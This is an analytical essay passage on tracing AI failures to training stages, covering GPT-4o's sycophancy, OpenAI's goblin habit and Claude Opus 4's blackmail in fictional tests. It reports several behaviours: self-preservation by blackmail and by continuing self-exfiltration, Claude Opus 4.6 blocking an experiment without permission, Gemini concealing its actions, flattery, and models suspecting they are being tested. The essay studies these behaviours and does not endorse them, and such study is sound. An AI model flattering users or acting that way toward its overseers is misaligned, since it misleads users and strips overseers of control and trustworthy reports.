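Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when training on human preferences makes a model more agreeable. ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Take a question from a user who holds a false belief, and let p be the probability that the model agrees with the user before this training. In an idealized version of the training, each possible answer has its probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. Let m₁ be the average multiplier for answers that agree with the user, m₀ the average for answers that correct the user, and Z the average over all answers. The rate of agreement then changes by

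p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

As an invented example, suppose the model agrees with false beliefs 20 percent of the time, and the average multiplier is 1.5 for agreeing answers and 1 for correcting ones. Agreement then rises to about 27 percent. With the same rewards, a model that starts at 1 percent reaches only about 1.5 percent.

So the size of the shift depends on how unsure the model was beforehand, how far the rewards favor agreement, and how hard training pushes. If any of these is zero, there is no shift, so each passes the but-for test. Because the factors multiply, there is no clear way to divide the flattery among them. The model's initial uncertainty also predates the April update, since earlier training (possibly as early as pretraining) determined how readily it agreed with people.

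The stage assigned to a failure can change even when the reward stays the same. A company could leave the chatbot's weights alone, have it write several answers to each question, and show the user the one that scores highest. Shapira and colleagues prove that this selection also favors whatever is overrepresented among the top-scoring answers. Users would see similar flattery from the same biased reward, but the failure would probably be recorded under "deployment" on an incident form.

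Shapira and colleagues consider OpenAI's explanation consistent with their mechanism. They also note that the evidence on sycophancy after preference training is mostly observational, and often doesn't show whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or their interaction is responsible. OpenAI could have narrowed this down by retraining the update several times, leaving out a different change each time. OpenAI does not report such a test in either of its accounts, and accordingly offers only an "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part".

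### The checks before release

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. So did those of the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version without their choosing it and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for harm by malicious users, so flattery was outside their main focus.

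None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

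The A/B test had a less obvious weakness. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. OpenAI had just added a reward for thumbs-ups, then checked the result partly by counting thumbs-ups. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well in that test. In Tempe, the braking pause depended on an attentive operator whom Uber had left alone in the car. In both cases, the safeguard was weak against a risk that another decision had created, and that connection is lost if the ChatGPT failure is labeled only "training" or "evaluation".

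Experienced OpenAI staff talk to each new model in what the company calls a "vibe check", and some of them did say that the new version "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources, however, say that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

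The label depends on how specific the testers' concern was. If they had only a vague unease, the evaluation stage failed to identify the problem. If they had named the problem, that stage worked well enough, and the failure lay with the people who heard the warning and released the model anyway. OpenAI's account partly supports the second reading. In it, the company describes weighing the testers' impressions against the good metrics, launching because the trial users liked the model, and later concluding that this was "the wrong call". When the longer account appeared, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) agreed, writing on his blog that the biggest miss was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

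### Three stages that pass the but-for test

On OpenAI's account, training, evaluation and the release decision all pass the but-for test, but with different degrees of certainty. The release decision clearly passes, because the public would never have used the update if OpenAI had held it back. A sycophancy evaluation would have helped only if OpenAI had acted on a bad result. OpenAI probably would have done so, since a bad score is harder to dismiss than a tester's impression, but it had already set aside one warning.

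Training is the least certain of the three, although most people would name it first. Without the April changes, the model would presumably have flattered users less, but it would still have flattered them. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it restored a version from late March called GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding. Part of the origin therefore lies before April, in training that OpenAI's two accounts barely cover.

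The release decision is also hard to assign to a stage. Most lifecycle schemes have no separate stage for it, so it would go under "deployment", together with system prompts and settings. People did briefly blame the system prompt. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the prompt to reduce the flattery while it prepared the rollback, which began on Monday and took about 24 hours. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI then announced a first fix and wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the change. The old one contained an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the new one contained an instruction to avoid "sycophantic flattery".

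OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause, as Willison noted in an update to his post, and other observers said that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was a stopgap. Anyone who filled in an incident form from McLaughlin's message would have recorded the stage where the fault was patched as the stage where it began, and cited an OpenAI employee as the source.

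Fixing the flattery through training took months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that, in early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 percent lower for free users and 75 percent lower for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o.

### A reward for one personality

The goblins did much less harm than the flattery, but OpenAI traced their causes much further. Its account, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), begins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI decided to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. "Goblin" was 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers than before the launch, and "gremlin" was 52 percent more common, but OpenAI did not find the increases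 especially alarming.

Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option used a system prompt that asked for an enthusiastic and playful mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of all goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the model had simply picked up a trend from the internet.

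The prompt explained some of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training that teaches models to take on a personality. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that models had written during reinforcement learning, matching those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

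That comparison is good evidence because Shapira and colleagues' formula applies to any feature of an answer, goblins as well as agreement. When training pressure is weak, a feature becomes more common if answers with it earn a higher average reward than answers without it. OpenAI measured very nearly that difference. It compared answers to the same task, which ruled out the possibility that some topics attract both goblins and high scores. OpenAI rewarded goblins unintentionally. It meant the signal to reward a playful style, and creature metaphors were one way of being playful.

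### How the habit spread to other personalities

A third of the goblin mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality, although the Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions during training, with and without that prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI took this as a sign that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to those without it, but anything else in the training that favored goblins everywhere would also have raised both rates.

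Partly motivated by the goblin case, Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested the transfer directly in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four habits, including putting the word "Goblin" in every answer. Each run trained one habit under one of 15 system prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. They then measured how often each model showed the habit under its own training prompt and under the others. The goblin habit appeared under most other prompts when it was learned under "You are a helpful assistant", but did not spread when it was learned under some of the more unusual prompts.

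Zhao and colleagues found that the habit spread more widely when the model's internal activity under the training prompt was closer to its activity with no added prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for the Qwen model and 0.59 for the Llama model, and this similarity was the best explanation they found for the spread. They suggest that a model has a shared default persona that influences all the others, so training that changes the default also changes the rest.

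The order of training also mattered, which may be why the goblin habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, even though the pattern above suggests that such a distinctive prompt might have contained it. When Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned a model with no system prompt and then trained a second habit under a particular one, the second habit spread more widely than it otherwise would have. This held for every pair of habits they tried. OpenAI's models go through many rounds of training, so the same reward could have stayed contained in a model with a different history. Whether this happened is unknown, because models of the size tested may behave differently from OpenAI's, and the goblin experiments trained the habit with examples, whereas OpenAI used a reward.

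### Why GPT-5.5 still had it

In mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. The next model, GPT-5.5, never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.5 still had the goblin habit because it had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The habit may have entered its training through a loop that OpenAI describes. The reward favors a playful style, and some playful answers contain goblins, so goblins become more common in the answers the model writes during reinforcement learning. OpenAI reuses some of those answers as fine-tuning examples, and a model trained on them becomes more likely to write about goblins. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning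 data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Finding goblins in the data shows that the loop could have operated, and it is a plausible explanation. But OpenAI doesn't report how much those examples contributed, or whether the Nerdy reward was still active while GPT-5.5 trained. If it was, the model may have learned to mention goblins partly from that reward, the original source of the habit.

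Either way, the trained model had the habit in its weights, and OpenAI employees testing it in Codex noticed immediately. Retraining would have taken time, so OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt. The instruction, reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. It appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*.

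The goblin ban in the prompt was a deployment-stage remedy for a fault that came from training. It was sensible because it took effect at once and the fault was minor, but it did not remove the cause. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban, for anyone who wants "to let the creatures run free", and this command would be pointless if the prompt had removed the habit.

The same kind of fix could fall well short for a more serious habit. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to comply with harmful requests. The original model had complied with none, while the trained model complied every time when it had no system prompt. A system prompt telling it to refuse reduced its compliance rate to 26.2 percent.

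### What a loop does to a sequence of stages

Sorted by the four senses of a stage label, the two faults look alike.

| Sense | Flattery in GPT-4o | Goblins in GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Post-training: several changes merged | Post-training: a reward for one personality |
| Missed detection | Evaluation: no sycophancy test; release: testers overruled | Monitoring: early rise judged minor; data preparation: goblins left in the examples |
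| Harm | Operation | Internal testing, then operation |
| Remedy | Deployment: new prompt, then rollback | Deployment: new prompt; training of later models: reward removed, data filtered |

The flattery fits this layout fairly well because the rows all concern one update and follow the order of events: OpenAI trained the model, tested it, decided to release it and then withdrew it. No single row explains the flattery, which resulted from a combination of several changes and several weak checks.

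Lifecycle schemes put data collection before training, but in the goblin case training produced the data. If the loop worked as OpenAI describes, the reward led to goblin-filled answers, which then helped cause the next model's habit. "Data" and "training" are then both correct labels for the origin, and which came first depends on the model being considered. A form with a single stage field can't record both labels or how their order changes.

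Labeling each stage with a model version would put the stages back in chronological order. The chain would run from the reward in one model's reinforcement learning, to the answers that model wrote, to its successor's fine-tuning data, and finally to the successor's behavior. This entry would be much longer than "training", and the company would need to know which model wrote which examples.

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether a fault is in a feedback loop. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies models that developers repeatedly retrain on data the previous version has influenced. For example, a video site promotes whatever its model expects people to watch, which makes people watch it. In the paper's basic equation, the new model learns a stable part, such as the real quality of the videos, plus some multiple of the old model's prediction.

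The same arithmetic can be applied to the goblins if each model passes on a fixed share of its habit. Suppose a reward adds 10 goblins per 1,000 answers in every generation, and half of each model's goblins carry over to the next. The habit levels off at 20 per 1,000. If the company then removes the reward, the next three models produce 10, 5 and 2.5. If nine tenths carried over instead of half, about a third of the habit would remain after ten generations, and if everything carried over, it would never fade. Removing the reward stops new goblins from being added, but the share that carries over determines how long the habit lasts. Hardt proves that a strong enough penalty on large predictions during training can make the carried-over part shrink, however strong the model's influence on its data. Filtering creature words out of the training data has a similar purpose, which explains why OpenAI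 needed to filter the data as well as remove the reward to fix what it calls one root cause.

The use of model-written text in training doesn't show that the text was at fault, so it isn't a good reason to label the incident "data." *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) studies models that continue to update their weights while processing a long text. It compares a model that learns from text it writes as its weights change with one that learns from text written by a frozen copy of the original. Both train on generated text, and the feedback accounted for nearly all of the measured difference in harm between them. OpenAI's loop is much slower and runs between rounds of training, so the result may not carry over in full, but it suggests looking at the connection between the stages as well as at the stages.

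*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a paper on bias in models that train on synthetic data, distinguishes two ways one model can influence the next. In one setup, every new model starts from the same base and receives only fresh text from its predecessor. In the other, it also inherits the predecessor's weights. OpenAI's evidence on GPT-5.5 concerns the text. If the weights also carried the habit over, filtering the data would have fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI's account does not discuss that possibility.

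By OpenAI's account, the goblin loop stayed inside the company because the answers it reused came from training runs. The thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o instead used the reactions of people already talking to ChatGPT, so what users had liked about one version helped shape the next. OpenAI made this kind of loop permanent with GPT-5. A router decides which of several models should answer each question, and OpenAI trains it continuously on signals such as when users switch models and which answers they prefer. If the router goes wrong, it will be in training and in operation at the same time.

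### What the label was good for

Despite these complications, OpenAI's goblin investigation is a good argument for asking at which stage a fault entered. OpenAI traced the habit from live conversations to one personality, and from there to one reward signal, which its engineers could remove. Anyone who looked only at the published prompt would have placed both the problem and the fix in Codex. OpenAI could have stopped there too, adding a ban to every product and extending it whenever a new animal appeared.

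The narrow label helped, because "training" would have covered all of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which no engineer can remove. In the flattery case, OpenAI never traced the fault to a particular change within the merged update, so its quickest reliable remedy was to withdraw the whole update, including the useful changes. Identifying a precise stage of origin is useful when the fault has a separable source, but investigators can't know in advance whether it does.

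OpenAI bases its confidence that it found the right source on the reward comparison and the pattern of mentions. The direct test would be to train a model from the start without that reward and with filtered data, then measure how often it mentions goblins. OpenAI's April 2026 account does not include such a test.

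## Claude's blackmail in tests: pretraining or post-training?

OpenAI traced the goblin habit to a reward in post-training. Anthropic investigated a more serious fault, attempted blackmail by its model Claude Opus 4, and concluded in May 2026 that it came largely from pretraining. The model attempted blackmail only in fictional test scenarios, so it harmed nobody.

### The test and the 96 percent figure

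Anthropic described the blackmail in its 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, called a system card. Testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer carrying out the replacement was having an affair. In the system prompt, they told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

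The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did this in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described its successor as more capable and sharing its values, and more often when they implied that the successor had different values. The testers had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred legitimate ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

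The better-known figure of 96 percent comes from a follow-up study, in which Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Fortune's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both blackmailed 96 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so 80 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", whereas real deployments usually offer more alternatives. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often these models would blackmail in ordinary use.

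### Anthropic's two hypotheses

*Teaching Claude why*, a May 2026 research post from Anthropic, sets out two hypotheses about the blackmail in tests. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded the behavior, or the behavior might have come from the pretrained model and post-training might have failed to discourage it enough. Anthropic now believes the second explanation is largely right.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the post, explains how this could work. During pretraining, a model reads many stories about AI, including science fiction in which the AI behaves badly. Post-training then teaches it to respond as a particular character, Claude. But nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behavior was chat without tools, and in the blackmail test the model was reading a company's emails and sending its own. Kutasov and colleagues think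 the model treated this unfamiliar situation as the opening of a dramatic story and continued the story the way its pretraining text would suggest.

Anthropic found evidence against accidental rewards when it put a smaller Claude model through a reduced version of its post-training. This version concentrated on alignment data, which is meant to make a model behave well. The rate of misbehavior fell slightly and soon leveled off. If accidental rewards had been teaching blackmail, the rate should have risen. Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes Anthropic's summary on X that post-training "wasn't making it worse" but "also wasn't making it better".

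Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether training for other abilities, such as coding, might have produced blackmail as a side effect. They rejected this because the models became better behaved during their reinforcement learning runs. But those runs used only tasks aimed at harmlessness and didn't test the effect of rewards for coding, so the published evidence doesn't rule out this possibility.

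Two other experiments point toward pretraining more directly. In one, a related test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that post-training had attached good behavior to the Claude character, and that the model fell back on behavior learned in pretraining when it played a different one. However, it still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude.

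In the other experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) of fiction about AI that behaves well, then gave it ordinary chat training. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. So text of the kind found in pretraining can change this behavior, but the experiment doesn't show that such text produced it. Similarly, in the triage case, the nurse-first rule protected dialysis patients without revealing that their records were missing.

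The similar rates across companies could result from either pretraining or post-training. Every developer trains on much the same internet, but other developers may also have relied on chat-based safety training, which would leave them with the same gap.

### The training changes and their effects

Anthropic's researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples closely resembling the tests, in which the AI always declined to misbehave. Across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime), the average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they used answers that also discussed the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

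A set of conversations totaling 3 million tokens worked at least as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like examples. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI itself has nothing to gain and no tools to misuse. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, the rate rose to 19 percent.

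They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. These models had received only light chat training, so their rates aren't comparable with Sonnet 4's. Finally, they added tool descriptions to ordinary safety training, though the model never needed the tools. Scores on the tests then improved faster, by a small but significant amount. This supports the diagnosis of a gap, because only the tools and system prompts changed, while the user requests stayed the same.

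Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test, meaning no blackmail at all.

### When an omission counts as a cause

If Anthropic is right, pretraining contributed to the blackmail by adding a tendency toward such behavior, and post-training by failing to remove it. Both stages pass the but-for test, since post-training would have had nothing to remove without the tendency, and the model would probably have declined if its safety training had covered tool use.

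But many other omissions also pass the test. Anthropic could have filtered stories about hostile AI out of its data, and novelists could have written more about friendly AI. Nobody would list the novelists on an incident form, because they weren't expected to make Claude safe. People usually count a failure to act as a cause only when someone was supposed to act. The Tempe operator's inattention counts as a cause because watching the road was her job, while the NTSB's report does not mention any bystander who might have shouted a warning.

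Whether post-training was a cause depends on what it was supposed to do. If people had only chatted with Claude Opus 4, the same training data would have had no gap worth recording. Anthropic says that chat-based training had been sufficient for models that people mostly used that way. The decision to have the model act through tools made the missing material an omission. Someone could reasonably label that decision "planning" and not list post-training as a cause at all.

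The 2025 system card is good evidence that Anthropic expected post-training to cover this kind of conduct. Anthropic noted that people were likely to use Claude Opus 4 with "more powerful affordances", meaning more access and more ability to act. It also reported that once the model believed it had begun to escape from Anthropic's servers, the model would usually continue. Ordinary training had not "substantially penalized" this, and Anthropic added specific countermeasures only very late. Since it added them to training, Anthropic evidently thought that training should prevent the behavior. By that standard, "post-training" is a fair label for the blackmail as well.

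Evaluation, however, worked as intended. The Claude 4 models were the first that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and the assessment found the problem. Anthropic published the assessment and judged that its findings did not amount to a major new risk.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Pretraining* that developers should work on alignment during pretraining as well as post-training. On their view, pretraining is also at fault for including too few examples of AI behaving well. Their experiments suggest that this shortage matters more than the presence of bad examples.

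### The Alignment Pretraining experiments

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI with a filter that flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. For others, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and behaved either badly or well.

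The researchers then gave every model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For example, an AI designing its successor might have to choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions about scenarios that the synthetic documents also covered. In both columns, the prompt told the model that it was an AI.

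| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 31% |
| Extra documents on badly behaved AI, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Extra documents on badly behaved AI, in the last 9 percent of training only | 67% | 47% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI, throughout | 9% | 12% |

The left column is direct evidence that training text about AI affects a model's later choices. Adding good examples helped far more than removing the discussion of AI. On the other 1,503 questions, for which the researchers had written no documents, the good examples still cut the rate from 40 to 6 percent, while bad examples throughout training left it at 40. There is therefore stronger evidence that good text helps than that bad text harms.

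Post-training barely changed the model pretrained on ordinary web text. The safety data used in post-training came from public collections that deal mostly with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while the test questions concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Anthropic found a similar gap in its own training.

The result in the third row is hard to attribute to a single stage. A model trained throughout on text about badly behaved AI started out worse than the ordinary model but ended up better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for post-training to target. When they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the finished model was worse than the ordinary one. So nobody can tell from the pretraining text alone whether it will make the finished model better or worse.

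### What the experiments leave open about Claude

These models were far smaller than Claude, and they answered multiple-choice questions rather than acting through tools. Their post-training left out the kinds of reinforcement learning that leading companies now use, and Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run per condition. Fiction about virtuous AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well for them than documents matched to the test scenarios, whereas Anthropic got good results from stories. The experiments show that pretraining text can have this kind of effect, but not that it caused Claude's blackmail.

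OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes closer to Claude's situation, but its results are less encouraging. OpenAI trained a model the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, using either the good or the bad examples. It then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The two versions still differed on the multiple-choice questions, though by less. They scored about the same in most of the chat tests and showed no clear difference across the tests with tools.

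Blackmail was one of the exceptions. The model that had read about well-behaved AI did better than the one that had read about badly behaved AI, as Anthropic's account predicts. But both did substantially better than a model that had read neither. This doesn't fit well with the simple claim that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail, since reading about badly behaved AI should then have made the model worse. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may help by making the topic of alignment more prominent to the model.

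### Whether the source is gone

Anthropic places the origin in pretraining but does not describe filtering hostile AI out of its pretraining data, and its remedies all come later. Training on the constitution documents is hard to assign to a stage, because the model learns from them as it does in pretraining, but after pretraining has ended. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) calls a similar step "midtraining" and also uses it to reduce this kind of misbehavior. After such late remedies, the model's weights may still contain what it learned from stories about hostile AI.

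Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show how a lesson from earlier training can survive without controlling behavior. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for dispatching fictional trading ships, which put certain rules ahead of profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit recommended the same ship. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. Both versions discussed and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation. In Claude's case the earlier lesson would be the bad one, and good behavior after later training wouldn't show that it had disappeared.

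Some of the perfect scores are stronger evidence than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Haiku 4.5's perfect score is weak evidence because it had similar training. Later models did not train on such scenarios, so their scores are stronger evidence.

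Even so, later models may recognize the test. Anthropic published the scenario in 2025, so the data used to pretrain models after that could include accounts of it. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words. In some runs where Claude declined to blackmail and never mentioned a test, the tool produced descriptions such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A model that declines because it suspects a test might act differently when it doesn't suspect one.

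The blackmail rate can also change with the model's internal state. According to the news site CMOtech, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed 22 percent of the time. The rate rose when Anthropic's researchers strengthened an internal pattern associated with desperation, and fell when they strengthened one associated with calm. A test that doesn't evoke the desperation pattern could miss the tendency to blackmail.

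A model with a perfect score on blackmail tests may still misbehave in other ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put newer models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment they had objected to. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 5. Both told the team what they had done, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro hid it in 11 of its 20 runs. The researchers were searching for failures, so these rates can't be used to rank the models. No one knows whether this behavior has the same source as the blackmail.

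Anthropic's diagnosis still matters for choosing a remedy, because training on documents and stories may address only some causes of a failure. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that such training would stop a model from learning to cheat if it were rewarded for cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports their caution, finding that training on synthetic documents does not protect a model against the wider misalignment that can result from learning to exploit its rewards. If rewards for coding or other skills contributed to Claude's blackmail, which the published experiments don't rule out, better stories would not address that cause.

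## An experiment that measures each training stage's effect

Training the model again with one stage left out or changed would be the most direct way to find out whether pretraining or post-training caused Claude's blackmail, but it would be extremely expensive for a model of that size. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) estimate the result of such a rerun from records of the original training. They call the problem accountability attribution and tested their estimates on models small enough to retrain.

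### The effect of skipping a stage

Training changes a model's weights through a long series of small updates, each based on a batch of examples. Zhang and colleagues define a stage as any set of these updates. A stage's effect is the final model's performance minus the performance of a model that skipped the stage's updates and went through all the others:

τ(S) = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S)

Here x is a test example, θ is the final model's weights, and "θ without S" is the weights the model would have had without stage S. The function γ measures performance, in the experiments by log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If the final model assigns the correct answer a probability of 80 percent and the model without the stage assigns it 40 percent, the effect is ln 0.8 − ln 0.4, or about 0.69. The effect is positive if the stage helped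 on that example and negative if it hurt.

The experiment applies the but-for test and also measures the size of each stage's effect. It examines one particular model, which suits an incident investigation because the investigation is about the model that caused the harm. Many other methods for tracing behavior to training data describe the average model that a dataset would produce.

However, only one of the two models exists, and subtracting the stage's updates from its final weights wouldn't produce the other. A model that had skipped the stage would have made different mistakes in later training, so every later update would have been different.

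### Carrying one update forward

The estimator starts with the training records, which show exactly how a single update changed the weights and the momentum (a running total of recent updates that carries over into the next one). It then calculates how that small difference would have changed at the following step.

Whether the difference between the two versions shrinks or grows at the next update depends on how the loss (the training error) curves around the current weights. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, the update pulls both versions toward the same low point and the difference shrinks, but if it is shaped like a ridge, the update pushes them apart. Repeating the calculation for every remaining step gives an estimated difference in the final weights. Multiplying that difference by how sensitive the model's performance is to each weight gives the effect of the original update, and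 adding up the effects of all the updates in a stage gives the effect of the stage.

Suppose a model has a single weight and is trained without momentum. An update moves the weight by 0.5, and each later step shrinks the resulting difference by a tenth. After ten steps, 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17, remains. If performance improves by 2 for each unit of weight, the update's effect is about 0.35. In a real model, a large matrix that changes at every step replaces the 0.9.

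The most compute-intensive part of this calculation doesn't depend on the test example, so once it is done, an investigator can estimate the stage's effect on a newly discovered behavior with little extra work. But the estimate is a linear approximation. It assumes that the two models stay close together, and it adds up the updates as though they did not interact.

### Tests against actual retraining

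Zhang and colleagues began with MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. In one test they trained a small network on digits other than 4, then inserted a single 4 at the thirtieth step. The estimator gave that step a large positive effect on recognizing other 4s, a slightly negative one on 9s, which look similar, and almost none on 2s. In another test they shifted the labels in five consecutive batches, so that 0s were labeled as 1s, 1s as 2s, and so on. The estimator marked those batches as harmful.

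They then trained models in three stages, each on different data, and retrained them skipping one stage at a time. The table shows how closely the estimated effects correlated with the real ones across test examples.

| Task | The three stages | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizing digits (MNIST) | Upright images, then turned 45 and 90 degrees | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
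| Spotting blond hair in photographs (CelebA) | Three sets of 1,000 faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Flagging toxic comments (CivilComments) | Comments with a religious, a racial and a gender term | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Finding enlarged hearts in chest X-rays | Patients in the US, Spain and Vietnam | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Most of these correlations are high, but at 0.55 the estimates account for only about 30 percent of the variation in the retraining results. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues adapted an older method that traces the influence of individual training examples. It did almost as well on MNIST and slightly better on the first X-ray stage, but worse on the other eight stages.

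Each correlation compares test examples within a single stage, and it would stay the same if every estimate for that stage were doubled or raised by the same amount. The estimator could therefore rank the examples correctly and still be wrong about which stage mattered most, or even about whether a stage helped.

Another experiment comes closer to testing that. In CelebA, hair color correlates with gender, so a network meant to detect blond hair may learn to rely on gender instead (a spurious correlation). Zhang and colleagues divided one training run into ten stages, estimated how much each stage helped the network predict gender, and retrained without the stages that had the strongest effects. Skipping the two that helped most lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, or its probability by about 11 percent. Skipping the stage with the most negative effect raised the log-likelihood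 by 0.086. Less training can't explain both results, because they go in opposite directions.

The same approach worked on the toxic comments, where the shortcut was the mention of a religious identity. Skipping the three stages that contributed most to the shortcut weakened it, and skipping the two that worked against it strengthened it. So the scores had the right sign, at least for the stages where they were largest. Skipping the contributing stages reduced the shortcuts but did not eliminate them, and Zhang and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic tool because skipping a stage may have side effects.

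### Faults spread across all of training

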